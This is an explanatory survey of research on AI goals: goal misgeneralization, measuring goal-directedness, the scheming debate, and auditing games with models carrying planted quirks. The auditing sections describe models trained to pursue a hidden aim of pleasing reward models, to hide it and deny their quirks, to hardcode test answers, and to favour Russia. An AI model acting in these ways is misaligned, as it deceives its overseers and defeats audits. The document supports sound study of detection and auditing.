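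The agents' preferences also depended on their training history. After learning a second goal, they still favoured features of the first, even when the second goal did not share them. If the two goals had a feature in common, the agents' preference for it grew stronger, while their preference for the new goal's other feature grew much less. Training on the same two goals in the opposite order could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences. Brown and Young built a model with only a few parameters that accurately predicts an agent's preferences from its training. But the details may not carry over to other set-ups. Shape tended to matter more than colour for Brown and Young's agents, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent went for the yellow gem.

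Developers can often prevent the failure once they know which goals they need to tell apart. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to go for the coin anywhere. The cheese task required more variation, and agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

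*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training an agent to minimise its largest expected *regret*, the gap between the reward it earned and the most it could have earned. The usual method maximises the average reward over random levels, so an agent that ignores the coin loses little if the coin rarely moves. With the proposed method, levels with a moved coin matter even if they are rare. In simple grid worlds, methods based on this idea were more robust, though they did not always find the policy with the smallest maximum expected regret. They also need some levels in which the two goals lead to different behaviour, and developers may not think to include them.

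Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm that needs no rewards from the new levels. It compared images from 50 of those levels with the rewards the agent had received in training, and produced two candidate goals that amounted to "coin" and "right-hand end". A person can pick the right one by looking at one image for each. After more training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The training rewards could not have supplied the single bit of information in the person's answer, because both goals fitted them equally well.

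### Wanting something else, or wanting it badly

We could still say that the agent wants the coin but is mistaken about where coins are. Its behaviour when the coin is moved is evidence against this only if we assume that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants. A similar question came up with KataGo's rings.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that observation alone cannot determine an agent's preferences. They were studying machines that infer what people want by watching them. They describe an agent's behaviour as a *policy* π, a complete rule for what to do in every situation, and split it into two parts. A *reward function* R gives the value the agent places on each action in each situation. A *planner* p turns the reward function into a policy, and includes the agent's intelligence, biases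 and blunders. An observer who knows the policy perfectly looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it, so that p(R) = π.

Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π regardless. The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. But Armstrong and Mindermann list three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any can be. Applied to the coin agent, they are:

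- A reward of zero for everything, and a planner that outputs π whatever the reward. The agent wants nothing and happens to run right.
- A reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The agent wants to make exactly the moves it makes.
- The negative of that reward, and a planner that picks the action with the lowest. The agent hates every move it makes and always chooses the worst.

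Any pair must contain enough information to produce π, and these pairs contain little else. The sensible explanation, that the agent likes coins but has a fixed idea of where they are, takes longer to describe. Even if an observer found the sensible pair, reversing the signs of both parts would give an agent with the opposite desires, the same behaviour and a description of about the same length. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. This depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is simpler, so they claim the result only for "reasonable" languages.

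The second absurd pair also shows that any behaviour maximises some reward function. Saying that an agent maximises *something* is therefore as uninformative as attributing beliefs and desires to Dennett's lectern. The claim is informative only if we first specify the goal or restrict the kinds of goal allowed.

More tests would not remove the problem, because the proof holds even if we know what the agent does with the coin in every possible place. We need assumptions about how agents' goals and abilities fit together, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. In CoinRun, it seems fair to assume that an agent that dodges moving monsters is not hopelessly confused about a coin in plain view. That assumption is less safe for a system that sees things people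 cannot, or that has gaps like KataGo's.

The result also applies only to someone who knows the policy and nothing else. Developers know how they trained an AI and can inspect its activations. For example, Brown and Young's model bases its predictions on training history. This doesn't prove that the agents really want the objects, but it makes some descriptions of the agents far more useful than others.

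### When the goal is known and the beliefs are not

Knowing an agent's goal does not always make the agent predictable either. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an observer who knows what the agent is trying to maximise and that it always chooses the action it believes is best. They also assume that the agent correctly understands the effects of its actions in its training conditions, but the observer does not know what the agent believes about other conditions.

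Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the training data, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment A works for all of those patients, and treatment B for half of them. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which gives them all good blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI choose?

A's successes among patients who would have had good blood pressure anyway amount to 40% of all patients, and B's to 20%, so A leads by 0.2. Nobody has seen what either treatment does for the other 60% once the drug has changed their blood pressure, so the AI could believe that only A works for them, or that only B does. The AI could therefore estimate A's overall advantage as anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, and the observer cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

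In a simple case like this, the observer can rule out a choice only if the alternative's known lead is larger than the share of cases that are new. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this condition and show that it is exact. Whenever it fails, two sets of beliefs fit everything the agent has done but would lead it to different choices. They also show that observers cannot work out from behaviour alone whether an AI considers its own decisions fair or harmful.

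In CoinRun, every level with a moved coin is a new case, so people who had watched only the training levels could not have ruled out either behaviour, however long they watched. An agent that wants its reward and believes the reward comes from the right-hand end will act just like one that wants the right-hand end for its own sake. In the medical case, by contrast, the observer could at least be sure that the AI would choose A if 95% of patients already had good blood pressure and A had a lead of 0.2 among them.

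### Measuring goal-directedness

Any behaviour fits some goal, so it is more useful to ask how well a *particular* goal predicts what an agent does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of this called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which formalises the idea behind Dennett's intentional stance. MEG finds the policy that pursues the goal and best fits the agent's behaviour, then measures how much better than chance that policy predicts the agent's choices.

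Real agents make mistakes, so it would be too strict to compare them only with a perfect pursuer of the goal. MacDermott and colleagues use a whole family of imperfect ones. For a single decision, each member of the family picks an action *a* with probability

π_β(a) = exp(β·u(a)) / (the sum of exp(β·u) over all the actions)

where u(a) is how well the action serves the goal on average. The number β says how strongly the goal governs the choice. At β = 0 the policy picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. For any given level of success, this is the most random policy that achieves it, so it assumes nothing about the agent beyond the goal and how well the agent does. That is where the "maximum entropy" in the name comes from. With *n* possible actions, the score is

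MEG = (the highest average of ln π_β over the agent's actual choices, for any β) − ln(1/n)

The last term is what blind guessing would score. If there are several decisions in a row, their scores add up.

Suppose a very small version of CoinRun has one decision per episode, left or right, and the agent goes right 90% of the time wherever the coin is. In training, the coin is always on the right, so for the goal "coin", let u be 1 for right and 0 for left. The best-fitting policy also goes right 90% of the time, with β = ln 9, or about 2.2. Its average log probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325. Random guessing would average ln(1/2) = −0.693. The goal's score is the difference, 0.368 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The calculation for "right end" is identical, so it also scores 0.368.

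Now put the coin on the left in half the episodes. "Right end" still predicts right every time, and its score stays at 0.368. But the agent now moves towards the coin only half the time, 90% when it is on the right and 10% when it is on the left. No policy that follows the coin predicts this better than guessing, so the best β is 0 and "coin" scores 0. Other positions of the coin give the following results:

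| Position of the coin | How often the agent moves towards it | "Right end" | "Coin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 90% | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Left in a tenth of episodes | 82% | 0.368 | 0.222 |
| Left in half of episodes | 50% | 0.368 | 0 |
| Always left | 10% | 0.368 | 0.368 |

The last row has a positive score even though the agent almost always moves away from the coin, because the definition allows β to be negative. A policy with β = −ln 9 avoids the coin 90% of the time and predicts this agent very well. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that does as badly as possible by some goal can score as highly as one that does as well as possible, since neither result is likely to be an accident. They suggest that anyone who dislikes this could give a negative sign to the scores of agents that do worse than random choice, which would make the last entry −0.368, but they use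 the unsigned version for simplicity.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect one thing only by way of another, its behaviour looks at least as directed towards the intermediate step as towards the final one. In CoinRun's training levels, the agent could get the coin only by reaching the right-hand end, so MEG could not have been higher for the coin than for the right-hand end until someone moved the coin.

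MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid with a goal square and a cliff. As expected, agents that made more random moves scored lower. When the researchers enlarged the goal to cover more squares, even perfect agents scored lower, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that an agent is trying to reach it. But the score stayed high when the researchers searched for the goal that best fitted the agents' behaviour. The agents headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted their moves better. A developer who tests only the goal they had in mind could likewise get a low score for an agent that is strongly pursuing a different one.

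Scores also depend on which variables people choose to measure. If they measure an agent's goal-directedness towards its own actions, every agent that never acts randomly gets the highest possible score, for the same reason as in Armstrong and Mindermann's second pair. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. If the chosen variables leave out what an agent cares about, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues treat MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness, so a low score does not show that an agent has no goal.

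### Whether the goals are real

An agent can have a high MEG score without representing the goal internally. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) defends *goal reductionism*, the view that talk about goals is just a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. On this view, an AI learns many habits for different situations, and people may or may not find it helpful to sum them up as a goal. The opposing view, *goal realism*, holds that the goal comes first and explains the behaviour.

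Belrose and Pope were responding to a worry about *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims until it can safely pursue its own. One argument for this worry, from AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, is that a great many goals would lead an AI to scheme and still do well in training, whereas a well-behaved AI's goals have to be fairly specific. Belrose and Pope answer that this kind of counting would also lead us to expect that neural networks never generalise, because far more functions fit the training data and fail elsewhere than fit the data and succeed elsewhere. Yet a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers learned to do other sums. Belrose later called the attack on goal realism "an argument in the alternative", and the main objection to counting does not depend on it.

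In the discussion that followed, one reader noted that moving the coin in a few percent of CoinRun levels made the agent seek coins, although it could have learned any of a vast number of odd rules that also fitted those levels. Another replied that even when simpler rules are given more weight, most of the rules that do well in training are not the ones people want. Both comments are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann. A bias towards simplicity may well help determine what behaviour an agent learns, but it doesn't determine which goal we should read into that behaviour.

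Belrose and Pope's case against realism draws on an old puzzle about frogs. A frog snaps at flies, but small black dots in its surroundings are often flies, so a frog that aimed at black dots would eat just as well. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which it aims at, and he attacked the theory of natural selection for not supplying one. Belrose and Pope reply that real goals are never that precise. Evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and training only has to do the same for AIs. This answer is sensible for the frog but less reassuring about CoinRun, where the agent also behaved well in every situation its trainers had prepared it for.

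They also argue that finding an objective inside an AI would not let us predict what it will do. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model suggests many ways to carry out an operation, and a second network picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough suggestions to choose from, this system would find plans that fool the second network, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than plot ingenious ways to avoid lawsuits. The CoinRun experiment gives this argument some support, since the critic's estimates failed to predict where the actor would go.

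Carlsmith replied that goals do sometimes explain behaviour in a stronger sense. Someone who buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there has in mind both the goal and how the ticket serves it. He agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AIs had goals only in the reductionist's sense. But he thinks an AI that planned as people do, by reasoning explicitly about how to reach its goals, would have goals in the stronger sense. Another critic pointed out that goals might reduce to a mechanism inside the system rather than to behaviour.

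Carlsmith, in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, describes what that mechanism might look like. In a cleanly goal-directed AI, one part stores the goal and another works out how to achieve it, so changing the stored goal would redirect all the AI's abilities towards the new one. In a messy one, the apparent goal comes from a tangle of habits and impulses that no one can neatly divide into goals, beliefs and skills. He puts humans somewhere in between. People can plan for unfamiliar tasks, but a bond trader also relies on rules of thumb that would fail in another market. Belrose and Pope think training will rarely produce the clean design, because keeping a planner ready for any possible goal wastes capacity on goals the AI does not have. Carlsmith also expects some messiness, so the two sides differ mostly in degree on this question, but he thinks demand for AIs that can handle new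 obstacles will favour explicit planning.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reject the idea that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score such as MEG shows only how well the modeller's chosen formal model fits a system. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want cheese, this particular cheese, or an end to its hunger, and someone has to decide which of these to test. When several agents react to each other, the calculation quickly becomes intractable. They also mention a mouse in a maze without cheese, where wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. MEG gives every mouse in that maze a score of 0, which seems right if the score measures evidence.

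Their point about choosing the model is a good one, but it doesn't support a conclusion as strong as theirs. Once people have chosen "coin" and "right end" as the candidate goals and decided where to put the coin, the scores of 0 and 0.368 are matters of fact, just as Dennett held that the success of a stance is a matter of fact.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a network will help either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another network to tell from the connection strengths which task each had learned. It did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because networks with very different connection strengths can achieve the same goal. But these networks only sorted data points into classes and did not act in any environment. Arghal and colleagues' probe, which read activations instead of connection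 strengths, roughly located their agent's goal, though perhaps not in a form the agent used.

Each side would therefore look for different evidence. Belrose and Pope would study the behaviour that an AI's training data illustrates and test which patterns persist in new situations. They think a difference between goals has no practical content if it would never affect behaviour in any possible situation. A realist would want to find the part of the system that stores the goal, change it, and see whether the agent pursues the new goal as skilfully as the old one. Rajcic and Søgaard would run agents in realistic simulations with other agents and record features such as persistence, without first deciding what the agents want.

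Carlsmith's test is whether an agent adjusts to new circumstances in ways that still serve the goal. A CoinRun level could test this if the only route to the right-hand end began with a detour to the left. An agent that wants to reach the end, and can plan, should take the detour, while one that has only a habit of moving right should get stuck against the first wall. Even a reductionist could use the result, because it would show which description of the agent to rely on in the next unfamiliar level.

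## Language models with planted quirks: testing whether auditors find them

Nobody had planned for the coin-collecting agent to run past the coin, so people could check a description of its goal only against more of its behaviour. Researchers who study language models often avoid this problem by planting a quirk themselves. They train a model to do something odd, ask people or programs that don't know what the quirk is to find it, and check their answers. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists study, and the exercise an *auditing game*.

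The answer key records what the trainers tried to plant, but training can produce something else, as it did in CoinRun. Researchers therefore check the model's behaviour before the audit starts. Otherwise, an auditor might get a bad mark for failing to find a quirk the model doesn't have. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested each of their models in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behaviour. Every model showed that behaviour more strongly than the model it was trained from.

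### A model that set out to please its graders

A *reward model* is a program trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Developers use it in place of those people when training a model by reward, because it can score far more answers than people could read. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, and to keep this aim secret.

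The model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, behaved strangely in dozens of ways. Anthropic later reused it to test a tool that translates activations into text. *Natural language autoencoders*, the paper on that tool, mentions that the model put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. The model also recommended bottled water too often.

Nobody would predict these habits from the aim of being helpful, or predict one of them from another. A model that likes chocolate has no obvious reason to ask for a tip. The habits are connected by the hidden aim of doing what the model believes reward models enjoy. An auditor who attributes this aim to the model can next look for anything else it might believe reward models enjoy. The auditor can also predict that the chocolate should disappear if the model came to believe that reward models hate it, which nobody could infer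 from a list of habits.

Four teams of people tried to identify the aim without being told what it was, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three succeeded. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that one of the methods that worked was inspecting the output of a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool trained to break activations into features that each ideally correspond to a recognisable topic. Marks and colleagues also introduced a simpler method, in which the auditor gets the model to write the user's side of the conversation. A model that has learned not to reveal information when writing as the assistant may still reveal it when writing in another role.

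It is unclear how much the auditors learned from the model's internal workings. One criticism is that the autoencoders served largely to search the training data for passages that revealed the quirk. Anthropic later gave the same game to AI agents, and its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* names interpretability tools and a program that searches the training data by meaning as key to winning. Outsiders usually can't search a developer's training data, and if nobody planned a quirk, the data may contain no passage that describes it.

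Anthropic turned to agents because a human team can play an auditing game only once before it knows the answer, and there are too few experts to keep recruiting new teams. A single agent won only 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and it tended to get stuck on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, since Anthropic also used the game to develop them. The agents sometimes lose track of a long investigation in ways that people would not, so a tool that helps them will not necessarily help a human auditor.

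### Fifty-six models to audit

Testing one model with one secret gives a small sample. AuditBench has 56 models, all built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 behaviours among them. Some behaviours are hard to miss, such as constant flattery or a tone that becomes much more upbeat as the conversation goes on. Others appear only in certain contexts. One model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

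Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 *demonstrations*, conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. They trained others on 40,000 invented *documents* about tests in which a fictitious AI called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. During the audit, every model was told that it was PRISM-4.

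The models often confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. In the milder version, the model imitated replies from which another AI had removed the confession. The tougher version also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write. The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways and hid each planted version in two ways, which produced 56 models.

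The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always change the model's instructions and chat with it, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the auditor had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. It audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
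|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the auditor gives the model raw text to continue, with no sign that the text is part of a conversation. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first few words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The helper model generates many different inputs, runs them all and gives the auditor the whole batch.

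The three best tools all work on plain text. Tools that read or alter activations helped mainly with models that were trained on documents and had the milder training against confession. On those models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the tougher training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. The hardest models to audit were trained on demonstrations and had the tougher training. The agent succeeded on those models 22.2% of the time across all the tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

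Using text completion with the helper, the auditor found 86.6% of the behaviours in the document-trained models that had the milder training. This success is less impressive because those models had learned from documents that describe the behaviour, and text completion is a good way to make a model produce similar documents. The auditor may have been reading something close to a description of the behaviour it was looking for.

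*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar result from testing auditors on models with planted racial, gender and age biases in a clinical setting. Auditors who could only converse with a model did much better if it tended to state its bias, with a correlation of 0.79 between the two. They found racial biases most often and age biases least often. They were worse at catching models that act on a bias without ever mentioning it, which are presumably more worrying.

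### Evidence that the auditor fails to use

Several tools surfaced good evidence but didn't help the agent find the behaviour, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it. Without the helper, the agent found only about 15% of the behaviours that text completion reliably surfaced with the helper. When the agent had prefilling, it often wrote an opening that the model would probably have chosen anyway.

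Other tools distracted the agent from better leads. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of these runs its questions were about possibilities suggested by the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. As a result, the agent identified the models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified the models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 of 64, down from 60.

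The agent also misread evidence it already had. One of the models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries directly described the model's rising enthusiasm, but the agent interpreted it as sycophancy.

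Some of this may come from badly built tools. Steering means adding a chosen list of numbers to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction, here towards honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a new honesty tool that helped an agent find 83% to 91% of the behaviours in the document-trained models. With the original tool, the agent found only 35% to 39%, which was worse than with no steering. The new tool's makers attribute the improvement to a better way of applying the steering and better examples of honest and dishonest answers. A low score in AuditBench is therefore weak evidence of what a method could do after more work, but it does show that an auditor can't assume a tool is helping because its output looks relevant.

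### Reading single neurons

A sparse autoencoder is itself a trained network, so anyone using one has to trust its translation of the model. A more direct approach is to look at the model's own neurons, the simple units that make up its layers. Researchers had mostly given up on this with language models because a single neuron often activates on several unrelated inputs, concepts seemed to change form from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

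In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, argued in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that neurons are more readable than this suggests. They looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the model's running state, scaled by how active the neuron is, so one can check which words that list makes more or less likely. They found a neuron in a small Llama model that contributes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. Someone who saw only the inputs would think the neuron mixes up religion and hacking. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

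In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) audited models with planted behaviours by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Some of the models had a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Others had learned to misbehave generally from a narrow set of bad examples, or had picked up a preference from seemingly unrelated data. The paper reports that neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and that adjusting neurons steers a model about as well as trained methods do.

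Using neurons requires no extra training or labelled examples, which removes one step of interpretation between the model and the auditor. Shone and Dunlap still used a Claude agent or a similarity search to choose among the neurons, and relied partly on descriptions that another program had written. They also needed the original model for comparison.

People need much less help once they have a good hypothesis. In one of Anthropic's audits, an agent used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that the model recommends bottled water too often. It then asked the model some questions, and the model recommended bottled water in its answers. People can repeat that second step without understanding activations.

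### Four tests for a quirk

In a game, the organisers compare the auditor's answer with the key. The auditor has to decide what to submit without seeing it, on the sort of evidence that would also be available for an ordinary model. The audits and benchmarks suggest four tests that a proposed quirk should pass:

1. It predicts the model's behaviour in situations that the auditor had not yet looked at.
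2. The behaviour survives when the auditor puts the same situation in different words.
3. Methods with different weaknesses point to the same quirk.
4. Changing something inside the model removes, weakens or strengthens the behaviour.

The prediction has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. "Sycophantic" and "increasingly peppy" both fit a model that answers cheerfully, but only "increasingly peppy" implies that the tenth answer will be much more excited than the first, even if the user has said nothing to encourage it. The agent that confused the two could have discovered its mistake by running one long conversation in which the user stayed neutral.

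Rewording a prompt must preserve whatever triggers the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues describe each quirk as a *trigger* and a *reaction*. One of their models mentions submarines whenever a conversation turns to military matters, so it should do so however a military question is phrased, and hardly ever in other conversations. On prompts without the trigger, their directly trained models showed the reaction 0.14% of the time on average. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can easily remove it by accident. For example, the model that flatters Anthropic researchers will seem to have lost its quirk if the new wording leaves out where the user works.

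AuditBench has a good example of agreement between methods. One group of its models is sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws. Among the document-trained models with the milder training against confession, the agent noticed this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an *activation oracle* (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and 15 with prefilling and a helper. Prefilling doesn't use activations, so a fault in reading them couldn't explain its result. But the same agent interpreted all the evidence, and it could misinterpret the evidence from every tool in the same way.

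Changing a model's internals can mislead auditors, whether they add something or take it away. Strong steering can create a behaviour instead of revealing one. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty often produced false confessions of misalignment. Removing something gives better evidence, but the behaviour may only be hidden. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

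A quirk that passes all four tests may still not be a preference. One AuditBench model makes up references when users ask for sources on AI safety. Someone could predict this behaviour, reword the request and perhaps steer the model away from it without supposing that the model wants the references to be false. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones is also a stable quirk, and it looks like a misjudgement. The AuditBench models are also playing a character, PRISM-4, so one could say that Llama has no secret loyalty to Russia and is portraying a character who does. The tests can't settle that, though anyone who relies on the model's policy advice will get the same advice either way.

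### How often auditors see quirks that aren't there

An auditor who flags everything will catch every quirk, so a success rate means little without a false alarm rate, which AuditBench doesn't provide. All 56 of its models have a planted behaviour, and the agent is not penalised for submitting nine wrong guesses along with a right one. A guess scored as wrong might also be true, since Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove quirks that Llama already had.

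Anthropic came closer with an agent that writes tests for a specified behaviour. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and the failures were mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours. That result is good for confirming a suspicion, but much less so for searching a long list of possible quirks. Suppose each test is right 88% of the time whether or not the behaviour is present, and an auditor tests for 1,000 suspected behaviours, of which 50 are real. The tests will flag 44 of the real ones and 114 of the others, so only 28% of the flagged behaviours will be real. The auditor would need the other kinds of evidence to identify which ones.

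Szablewski and colleagues measured two sources of false alarms. The language model they used to judge whether replies showed a quirk flagged 0.02% of replies from models with no planted quirk when the prompt was unrelated to the trigger. They also scored the evidence about each model against the other models' quirks, to see how many matches a judge would find by chance. An activation oracle produced very few such matches. The *logit lens*, a simpler method that translates activations into likely words, often did no better than chance.

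### Are planted quirks too easy to find?

The main objection to all these games is that planting a quirk leaves marks that ordinary training would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence for this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They took 33 models with planted facts, habits or secrets and compared each model's activations before and after planting, using only the first few tokens of random web text unrelated to the quirk.

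Minder and colleagues exposed the quirk by amplifying the differences and adding them back to the model's activations, which made the model write text much like its training material. For example, a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers offered a "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An agent with this information identified the general subject of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the model, and the specific details more than 30 times as well.

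Minder and colleagues suspect a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can do slightly better by representing cake all the time. When they removed the difference from the activations, the model did worse on its special training material and better on unrelated text, which fits this explanation. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a similar concentration in the connection strengths. It isolates planted behaviour in AuditBench's models by keeping only the strongest direction in which training changed them.

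Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the examples that teach a quirk removed most of the trace left by training, although some models then learned the quirk less well. Szablewski and colleagues got less consistent results when they mixed the two in equal amounts. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, the quirk became harder to find in two and easier to find in two, with little difference in the other four.

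They had more success when they changed how the model acquires the quirk. They trained small models to believe false facts about baking, prefer Italian food or bring up submarines, and adjusted the training so that each version of a quirk appeared about equally often. In the most realistic version, they rewrote part of the data from an ordinary training stage in which the model learns which of two answers is better. An investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk in these models 10.8% of the time, compared with 41.1% across all the directly trained models.

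Copying a quirk from one model to another also made it hard to find. A "student" model learned by imitating the answers of a "teacher" that already had the quirk, and the investigator succeeded with 16.3% of students on average. When the teacher had learned the quirk from pairs of answers after its normal training, the investigator succeeded with only about 6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the special training texts have an unnatural style, which leaves traces in the teacher but not in the ordinary-sounding answers that the student imitates.

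These experiments largely support the objection to reading activations, at least for models of about a billion parameters with harmless quirks. They also show that the benchmarks are hard to use for ranking tools, because the type of training that was easiest to detect often varied from quirk to quirk. Most of the strong results depended on comparing the model with an earlier version of itself, and an auditor of a new commercial model may have no suitable version to compare it with.

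Planted quirks can also be harder to find than natural ones, however. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess their quirks, while a quirk that arises by accident may be easy to see. The agent in the grid world, for example, did not hide its interest in keys. A tool's results on planted quirks might therefore understate, as well as overstate, how well it finds natural ones.

Researchers have begun to audit models without planted quirks. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes experiments on such models. It treats fast learning of a behaviour as a sign that the model may already have it, though the method is sensitive to how much of the model the auditor allows to change.

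Anthropic has also used its agents on models before release. One agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, had found 7 of 10 planted behaviours in trials. It later found behaviours that Anthropic described in its report on Claude 4, including a "spiritual bliss" state that the model tends to drift into. The agent produces many suspicious transcripts, which people then have to read. They can reword the prompts to see whether a behaviour returns, but without a list of planted quirks to check against, they can't tell how many others the agent missed.

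## Language models asked to choose: whether their answers form preferences

Researchers cannot check the leanings that a language model picks up by itself against a known answer, as they can with quirks they planted. Training a model to be helpful gives it no obvious reason to favour a kayak over a pet parrot. If it still chooses between such things consistently, we cannot explain its choices by a standard of good that we knew beforehand, and we may be inclined to say that it has preferences.

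Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models, all from 2024 or earlier, to make choices of this kind. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. In some, the model receives a kayak or becomes a fry cook at McDonald's. In others, global poverty falls by 10% or an asteroid devastates the Earth. The researchers showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

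The models don't receive what they choose, so their answers are *stated preferences*, which people learn about by asking, rather than *revealed preferences*, which people infer from what someone does.

### From answers to utilities

A *utility* is a number that says how much someone values an outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so Mazeika and colleagues used a *Thurstonian model*, which treats each utility as a quantity that varies from one occasion to the next. The utility of outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μx and variance σx². The probability that the language model chooses x over y is then

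P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the kayak's mean utility is 1 higher than the parrot's and each variance is 0.5. The square root is then 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should pick the kayak 84% of the time. If each variance were 2, the square root would be 2, and the figure would fall to Φ(0.5), or about 69%.

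A computer finds the means and variances that best fit the answers. These resemble the Elo scores that Brown and Young gave to objects in mazes, and can be used to predict choices in the same way. If a horse has a mean utility 1 lower than the parrot's, again with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak over the horse with probability Φ(2), or about 98%, even if nobody has asked it to compare them.

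Such predictions fail if the choices form a *cycle*, as when a model picks the kayak over the parrot, the parrot over the horse and the horse over the kayak. No set of numbers can rank all three in agreement with those answers. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The rate was below 1% for the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested.

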